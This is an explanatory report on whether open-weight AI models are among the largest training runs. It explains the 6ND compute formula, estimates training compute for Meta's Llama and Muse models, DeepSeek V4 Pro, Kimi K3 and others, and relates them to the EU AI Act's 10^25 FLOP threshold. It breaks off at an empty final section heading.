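# Open-weight AI models among the largest training runs, and how policy treats them

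## What are open-weight models and training compute?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and others use the model through an app or a paid interface. Open weights are common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 developers of language models and marks 21 of them as offering weights for download. But downloadable models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were about 400 times as large as others. The number of open models is therefore less useful to a regulator than knowing whether any of the largest training runs are open, and whether that matters for governing them.

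Whether open-weight models are among the largest training runs could matter because the European Union's AI Act and some laws in the United States attach duties to a model according to how much computation went into training it. Open release also limits what anyone can do about a model afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights once the public has copies of them. It also describes a policy debate between people who want open-weight models to face stricter testing before release and people who want to exempt them from duties such as reporting to regulators.

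### Parameters, weights and tokens

A language model is a long calculation that predicts text. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The model multiplies and adds those numbers in a series of layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in this calculation. Nearly all of them are weights, which are numbers that multiply other numbers, and most writers use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably.

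Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to make it slightly smaller. In pre-training, the first and usually by far the longest phase, developers repeat this over a huge, general collection of text. In post-training, they use smaller, more specific datasets to shape how the model answers questions, follows instructions or reasons.

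Developers measure the text in tokens, which somewhat outnumber words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted a collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model today, is roughly 7 trillion words.

Training a model produces a set of files full of numbers. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without paying for the original training again.

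### From closed to open source

Developers have many options between keeping a model entirely private and publishing everything about it. The table below follows the seven levels of access that Bengio and colleagues set out. The example of a fully open model comes from *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

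| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or interface | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Access through code | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through code | Have the developer's servers train a version for their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
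| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Download all of it, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download, use, modify and share all of it | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

People usually call a model closed if it is in one of the top four rows. Models in the bottom three rows are open-weight by the definition above, since anyone can download their parameters. Only models in the last row are open source.

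Companies often blur the distinction between open-weight and open-source models in their announcements. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

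Under that last requirement, the Open Source Initiative sets different rules for training data depending on whether developers can legally share it. Developers must share data that they may lawfully pass on, and they must say where to get data that is publicly viewable or on sale. They must describe in detail any data that they cannot share at all, such as medical records, so that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

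Some critics hold that a model is not open source unless all of its training data is available, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or inspect it. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it entirely from fields like medicine. The critics are right about reproduction, because a hospital that substitutes its own records will get a similar model but not the same one. The disagreement hardly matters, though, for working out how much computation a model took. A developer who publishes its training code, settings and a complete description of the data has, in practice, disclosed how much text it trained on, while one who publishes only weights has not.

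Few well-known models meet the definition. When volunteers tested it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have met it under a different licence. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. Bengio and colleagues also decline to call Meta's Llama models open source, because Meta restricts their use and has released code for running them but not for training them.

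The weights are the most important part of a release for governance. Özcan and colleagues argue that access to them lets someone repurpose a model, whatever else the developer withholds, and that licence terms forbidding misuse are often hard to enforce. Withholding the training code prevents outsiders from rebuilding a model from scratch but does little to stop them from altering one they have downloaded.

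### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A training run has a total, much as a journey has a length.)

A simple method for estimating a language model's total training compute goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. It starts by counting the operations in the forward pass, when a token passes through the model. Each weight multiplies one number, and the result goes into a running sum. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

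In training, a backward pass follows the forward pass and works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because every layer needs two calculations of the same size. One finds the correction for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the layer before it. Each takes about 2N operations, for a total of about 4N. If a developer freezes some of the weights, leaving them unchanged, they need no correction, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, counts four operations per frozen parameter instead of six.

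Forward and backward together therefore come to 6N operations per token. Multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts use no computation for that token.

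Two invented models show how much this matters. Suppose that a developer trains each of them on 10 trillion tokens, or 10^13.

A dense model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, needs 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens.

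The mixture-of-experts model is ten times larger but takes less than a third of the compute to train. Using its full trillion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 33 times too much. That figure exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the model's real total is well below it. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute, though it still determines how much memory a user needs to run the model.

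An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. At that speed, a single H100 would need around 190 years to train the invented dense model. Chips in real training runs reach only 20 to 60 per cent of their theoretical speed.

### What the formula omits

The estimate uses a fixed amount of computation per token, but part of the computation grows with the length of the passage. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it, so longer passages require more comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues calculated this extra term but left it out because it was small for the models they studied. For a model of the standard shape in their paper, the ratio of the extra term to the main one is the length of the passage divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the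 number of values that represent each token.

If the invented dense model had 83 layers and a width of 10,000, training it on passages of 8,000 tokens would add about 7 per cent to the estimate. Passages of 120,000 tokens would double it. Developers usually use very long passages for only a small part of training, so the overall error is modest. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that had about 5 per cent of its training on passages of 131,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

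Studies also differ in what they count as a parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while the Chinchilla study of 2022 included them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that this choice can distort results for small models. In models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the embeddings are too small a share of the total to matter much.

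Post-training is a more serious omission. The formula can include it if the number of tokens used is known, but published token counts tend to cover only pre-training. Leaving it out used to make little difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that one major stage of post-training for Llama 3.1 405B, training on example answers, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, they put post-training at about 20 per cent of the total, so an estimate based on pre-training alone would have to rise by about a quarter. They say they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier, which is a reason to be wary of assuming a fixed share for newer models.

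Some methods also have the model generate its own training data, which can take far more computation than learning from it. The extreme case in the study is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. On the public evidence, language models are nowhere near that ratio, but reasoning models do learn partly from answers they generate themselves.

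The remaining omissions from 6ND are largely a matter of what one wants to count, so one model can have two defensible totals. Developers run many experiments and abandon some large runs, and 6ND includes none of that compute. Erben and colleagues would also exclude it, because it advances a laboratory's general knowledge and does not directly set the final model's parameters. They would exclude most of the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, because a developer can reuse that text for any number of models. However, they acknowledge that an explanatory passage of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards a model's total.

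Even with these gaps, the estimate is good enough for most purposes when N and D are public. If a developer keeps either secret, analysts have to estimate compute from the training hardware or the model's benchmark scores.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators chose training compute as a proxy because developers can estimate it before training and know it before release, when nobody has yet been able to test the finished model. Models trained with more compute have also generally predicted text better and been able to do more.

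Training compute correlates most strongly with performance on text prediction. The correlation is weaker for average scores across many tasks, and Erben and colleagues do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on any single task. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly call compute "an imperfect proxy" and defend it mainly as practical, because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that providers can calculate fairly easily.

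The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a language-generating model is general-purpose, and describes this as roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Both invented models are above this threshold and below 10^25 FLOP, where the presumption of systemic risk begins. To reach the higher threshold on the same 10 trillion tokens, a dense model would need about 167 billion parameters.

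## How large were Meta's Llama training runs?

Of the models Meta has released, only Llama 3.1 405B clearly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta began releasing the Llama family of language models in February 2023. It stated the number of parameters and training tokens for each generation, so anyone can estimate the training compute with the 6ND formula.

In the table below, the figures for the first three generations come from Meta's papers *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The figures for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick come from Meta's model card, a fact sheet for users, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces. The Behemoth figures come from Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The totals exclude post-training.

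| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
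| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Training compute grew about 70-fold in the 17 months between Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 405B. More training text accounts for a factor of 11 and more parameters for a factor of 6. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, so the whole increase in compute between them came from more text. Even the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the largest Llama 1 model took.

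The Llama 2 figure is slightly uncertain because Meta has published two token counts for the model. The model card gives 2 trillion, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion. The lower count would reduce the total to 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Checking the 405B figure

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all of its parameters count:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

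Meta reports using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. It set this compute budget before choosing the model's size. Its researchers trained small models on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, found the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget, and extrapolated the trend to the full budget, which was 3,800 times the largest of these. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. They also found that performance changes little with size near the optimum, so they could round up to 405 billion parameters without losing much.

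The hardware Meta used is consistent with a total of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a main stage of training on 16,384 H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second (41 per cent of its peak), or about 6.6 × 10^18 per second altogether. At that rate, the training would take 67 days without interruption, or 26 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The real run took longer because of interruptions, 148 of which Meta attributed to faulty chips. This calculation is more a plausibility check than an independent measurement, because developers calculate a chip's useful speed from a similar count of operations per token.

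The true total is probably a little higher, because 6ND leaves out attention. Attention adds about 4 per cent on the passages of about 8,000 tokens that made up most of the training, and more on longer ones. This is consistent with the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues calculated.

### Where the 405B ranks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of the listed models available when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, only Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has a higher estimate, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o are both at 3.8 × 10^25. An open-weight model's training run was therefore among the two or three largest known at the time.

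That ranking is less certain than the 405B's compute figure. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested the method on the 405B, it got 2.6 × 10^25 in one test and 4.6 × 10^25 in another. GPT-4o could easily have taken half or twice as much compute as the 405B.

The complete list, which stops in mid-2025, has six models with higher estimates than the 405B:

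- Grok-3 (xAI): 4.6 × 10^26
- Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic): 1.5 × 10^26
- GPT-4.5 (OpenAI): 6.4 × 10^25
- Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta): 5.2 × 10^25
- Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google): 5.0 × 10^25
- Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic): 5.0 × 10^25

The 405B ties with GPT-4o for seventh place, at about a twelfth of the estimate for Grok-3. Eight other closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. If all eight were larger, the 405B would rank around fifteenth. The list is also more than a year old, and newer models could only push the 405B further down.

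### Why the released Llama 4 models took less

Scout took about a ninth of the 405B's compute and Maverick about a seventeenth, although Meta trained both on more text. They needed less compute because they are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters, about 1/24 as many as the 405B. Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, so it takes up almost the same disk space as the 405B.

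Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3 but chose a dense one because it expected training to be more stable. By 2025 its priorities had shifted towards efficiency. Meta said that a mixture of experts gives better quality than a dense model for the same training compute, costs less to run and responds faster. Maverick fits on a single server with eight H100s, and a compressed version of Scout fits on one chip.

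Low running costs also explain why the training was so long. Touvron and colleagues argued in 2023 that a developer who expects heavy use should prefer a small model trained for longer to a large one that reaches the same quality sooner, because the small one is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter and Scout on about 2,350 tokens per active parameter.

Chip time supports the low estimates. According to the model card that Microsoft reproduces, pre-training Scout and Maverick took a combined 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours. Dividing their combined 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 240 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a quarter of an H100's peak in the common 16-bit number format. If the formula used total parameters instead of active ones, each chip would have needed to run at about 3,000 trillion operations per second, more than an H100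 can reach even in the 8-bit format that doubles its speed.

The estimates could be too low, since 240 trillion FLOP per second per GPU is rather slow for these chips. Meta reached 390 trillion on Behemoth. Even at that speed, 7.38 million GPU-hours would yield only about 10^25 FLOP for both models combined, so neither is likely to have passed 10^25 FLOP in its own training.

This count leaves out the compute Behemoth used to help train Maverick. Meta trained Maverick partly by distillation, using Behemoth's predictions as a target, and Behemoth had to process the text to produce them. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so running Behemoth over all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times as much as training Maverick itself. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by training the two models together and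 reusing forward passes that Behemoth's own training already required. Whether any of it belongs in Maverick's total is an accounting choice, much like the one about synthetic data, but including all of it would raise the total from well below 10^25 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25.

### What happened to Behemoth

Behemoth would have been Meta's largest open-weight model. When Meta previewed it in April 2025, it had nearly 2 trillion total parameters and was still in training. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It calls this figure preliminary because training was not finished, but classes it as high-precision because it is based on the model's parameter count and the amount of training data.

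That label seems generous, because Meta said that the "overall data mixture" for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens, but not that Behemoth trained on exactly that many. Scout trained on about 40 trillion and Maverick on about 22 trillion. If Behemoth's count was between those figures, its compute was between 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would only equal the 405B's, and 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

A commenter in the online discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* made a similar estimate at the time, 5 × 10^25, and was surprised that it was so small. Meta was using 32,000 chips, only twice as many as for the 405B, and the commenter had expected it to have at least 100,000 available.

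Meta seems never to have released Behemoth. The company's download page, *Llama 4 models*, offers Scout and Maverick. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed the model from June to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. A shortage of chip time is unlikely to explain the delay. At the speed Meta reported, 32,000 chips could perform 5.2 × 10^25 operations in about 48 days, and Meta had already post-trained a version and published benchmark scores for it in April. By July, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, was calling Behemoth an "epic fail".

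Outsiders do not know how much of the planned training Meta completed. This does not affect the ranking of open-weight models, because an unreleased model does not count as one.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta had long presented openness as both a principle and a strategy. In 2024 its researchers hoped that releasing its 405B model would spur innovation and help people develop more advanced AI responsibly. In April 2025 the company still said that open models were good for developers, Meta and the world.

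Llama 4's reception and the cost of competing put pressure on that policy. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data, according to *Life After Llama*. In June 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta needed to earn money from AI beyond advertising as it paid for new data centres and nine-figure salaries.

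In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, but did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) judged that the model would make Meta competitive again after Llama 4 if independent tests confirmed the company's benchmark results. Meta offered some partners a private preview and planned to sell wider access. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) also quoted a post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised new open models in the same family.

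The first of these was Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse to run on people's own computers. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, complaining that American restrictions were helping foreign laboratories. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, and did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

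Zuckerberg's main argument for releasing weights is that a few companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta does not apply that argument to its best models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would release the weights. Meta is also keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. In TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang says that Meta generally withholds its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons but still wants to offer good open alternatives. In 2024, by contrast, Meta released the weights of its flagship model.

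Meta has said much less about compute for Muse than it did for Llama. Claw Times, a minor news site, quotes Meta's claim that new training methods let Muse Spark match Maverick with "an order of magnitude less compute". If the claim is accurate, Meta could now reach Maverick's level with around 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Muse Spark is more capable than Maverick, so this figure is not an estimate of its total training compute.

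Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the open version's size as 816 billion parameters in total, with 42 billion active. If Meta pre-trained it on between 22 and 40 trillion tokens, as it did the released Llama 4 models, the compute was between 5.5 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end is almost exactly the EU's threshold, and post-training would add to the total. Both the token range and the share of post-training are guesses, so Muse Spark Open could be above or below the threshold. It is much less likely to have used as much compute as the 405B, since matching that model's pre-training compute would take about 150 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Scout.

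## How large are the other open-weight training runs?

No other open-weight model clearly took more compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. xAI's Grok-2 comes closest, at an estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for the 405B. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has far more parameters than either, but to match the 405B's training compute it would have needed about 61 trillion training tokens, 1.5 times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout.

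The table gives pre-training compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the 405B would be at 38 and the EU's threshold is at 10. "Calculated" means the total is 6ND, using known parameter and token counts. "Estimated" means the total comes from hardware, training time or benchmark scores, and a dash marks a number the estimate doesn't need. "Guess" means the token count is an assumption, ranging from Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion to Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion. None of the totals is a developer's own figure.

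The totals for Grok-2, Mistral Large 2, Nemotron-4 and Qwen2.5 come from Epoch AI. The parameter and token counts for the DeepSeek and Kimi models, OLMo 2 and K2-Horizon come from their developers. K2-Horizon's developer, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes the model in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The parameter counts for the remaining 2026 models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs.

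| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024; weights August 2025 | — | — | — | 30 | Estimated |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | — | — | — | 21 | Estimated |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 billion | 340 billion | about 9 trillion | 18 | Calculated |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 9.7–25 | Guess |
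| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 | Calculated |
| Probably Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 4.8–12 | Guess |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | November 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 4.6–12 | Guess |
| Meituan's 1.6-trillion model | November 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 4.5–12 | Guess |
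| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 3.9–10 | Guess |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | about 18 trillion | 7.9 | Calculated |
| K2-Horizon 32B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 2026 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 | Calculated |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | Calculated |
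| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 | Calculated |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | — | 1.5–4.5 | Estimated |
| GLM, August version (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 320 billion | 18 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 1.7–4.3 | Guess |
| K2-Horizon 375B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 2026 | 375 billion | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 | Calculated |
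| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | 15.5–40 trillion | 1.1–2.9 | Guess |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | March 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 | Calculated |

### The big runs of 2024

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes four whose weights anyone can now download: Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B. Their developers announced all four between June and August 2024.

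Nemotron-4 340B has the most reliable compute estimate of the three models that are not Meta's. Epoch AI used the dense model's parameter count and dataset size to estimate 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 9 trillion training tokens. That compute is less than half of the 405B's total, and no plausible correction would close the gap.

The figure for Mistral Large 2 is much less certain. Epoch AI based it on details of the earlier Mistral Large and the training cluster, along with benchmark scores, and labels it low-precision. The true total would have to be 1.8 times the estimate to match the 405B. Estimates from benchmark scores alone are off by more than that on average, so a match is possible, but nothing suggests that this estimate is too low.

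Grok-2 is the hardest to rule out as a match for the 405B. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the training time, the hardware available to xAI, and public statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, and labels the estimate high-precision. But a calculation from hardware depends on how much of the chips' theoretical speed the training achieved, and outsiders usually have to assume that number. If an analyst assumed 30 per cent and the chips actually reached 38, Grok-2 would have used as much compute as the 405B.

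xAI published Grok-2's weights in August 2025, a year after announcing the model. By then it had launched Grok-3, for which Epoch AI's estimate is about 15 times as high. Grok-2 was therefore one of the largest known training runs when xAI carried it out, but nowhere near the largest by the time the public could download the result.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 Pro is the largest recent open-weight run for which both numbers in the formula are public. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model has 49 billion active parameters and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens:

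6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The abstract gives the dataset as "more than 32T" tokens, and 32 trillion would make the total 9.4 × 10^24. With the more exact count, V4 Pro falls 3 per cent short of 10^25, a gap of about one trillion tokens.

The gap is so small that it depends on what the formula leaves out, mainly attention. DeepSeek began training on passages of about 4,000 tokens and later lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. To reduce the computation attention needs, the model compresses earlier tokens. About half of its 61 layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and the others store one for every 128. Every layer also attends to the most recent 128 tokens individually.

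In a passage of 4,096 tokens, the average token has about 2,048 tokens before it, so attention uses about 640 entries per token in each lightly compressed layer and about 144 in each heavily compressed one. Each entry takes about 262,000 operations, because 128 parallel attention units each do two calculations on a list of 512 numbers. Across all layers, attention takes about 6.2 billion operations per token in the forward pass. This adds about 6 per cent to the 98 billion operations needed for the 49 billion active parameters.

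Attention probably added less compute than that on short passages. DeepSeek packed several documents into each passage and stopped the model from comparing tokens across documents, so tokens in short documents had fewer earlier tokens to compare with. If that halved the compute used for attention, attention added about 3 per cent. The share rises again with longer passages. On this rough count, pre-training therefore took between 1.00 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold.

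Two smaller corrections roughly cancel out. The 49 billion parameters may include 0.9 billion in the embedding table, which the model reads from without multiplying. Leaving those out would lower the total by about 2 per cent. DeepSeek also added a layer during training that predicts one token further ahead. If the 49 billion excludes that layer, counting it would raise the total by about 2 per cent or slightly more.

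Post-training added more compute, which probably took the total past 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist version of the model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned from example answers and then from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. If post-training took 20 per cent of the total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek R1, the total was about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a share of a few per cent would probably be enough to pass 10^25.

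How to count the specialists is a judgment call, because DeepSeek didn't release any of them but the model it did release learned from them all. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a finished version replaced the April preview on 13 August 2026. It has the same basic structure but is better at multi-step tasks, and any further training behind that improvement adds to the total. V4 Pro's training compute is very probably above 10^25 FLOP by now, but only about a third of the 405B's.

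### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Neither the abstract nor Moonshot's launch announcement gives the number of training tokens. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter summary of the 47-page report by genaiassembling, gives a more exact figure of 104.2 billion active parameters but no token count. Rots, an independent programmer, rebuilt the design from the report and reproduced its parameter counts, but the documentation, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't include a token count either.

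Each token takes about 6.25 × 10^11 operations by the formula, so K3 passes 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens. The total depends on how far beyond that Moonshot went:

- 15.5 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2: 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- 33 trillion, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2.1 × 10^25
- 40 trillion, as for Llama 4 Scout: 2.5 × 10^25
- 50 trillion, which would keep K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters: 3.1 × 10^25
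- 61 trillion: 3.8 × 10^25, equal to Llama 3.1 405B

The low end is unlikely. According to genaiassembling's summary of the report, Moonshot argues that open developers have scaled up reinforcement learning and the computing time spent on answers much faster than pre-training, and that model size and training data now have to catch up. A company making that argument probably wouldn't have reused the token count of a model with a third as many active parameters. Even half a trillion more tokens would take K3 past 10^25.

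K3 could have used more training compute than the 405B. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens per active parameter for V4 Pro, and the same ratio would give K3 70 trillion tokens and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But that would take far more text than Meta used for Scout, and good text is scarce enough that training data does not always grow in proportion to model size. A reasonable guess is 30 to 40 trillion tokens, or 2 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's claim that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 does not narrow this range, because it compares the models' efficiency without giving K3's total compute.

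Post-training could add a good deal to K3's total. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can practise tasks, across training and evaluation. Converting that number into FLOP would require knowing how much text the model generated in each sandbox. If pre-training used 33 trillion tokens, post-training would have had to take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for K3 to match the 405B's pre-training. That would be 46 per cent of K3's total, more than double the share that Erben and colleagues found for DeepSeek R1.

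Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka dates to 4 November 2026 and describes as further post-training of K3. Its total training compute is therefore K3's plus an unknown amount. K3 and K3.1 Pro are the only open-weight models since 2024 with a realistic chance of having exceeded the 405B's training compute, but the evidence does not show that either did.

### The other models of 2026

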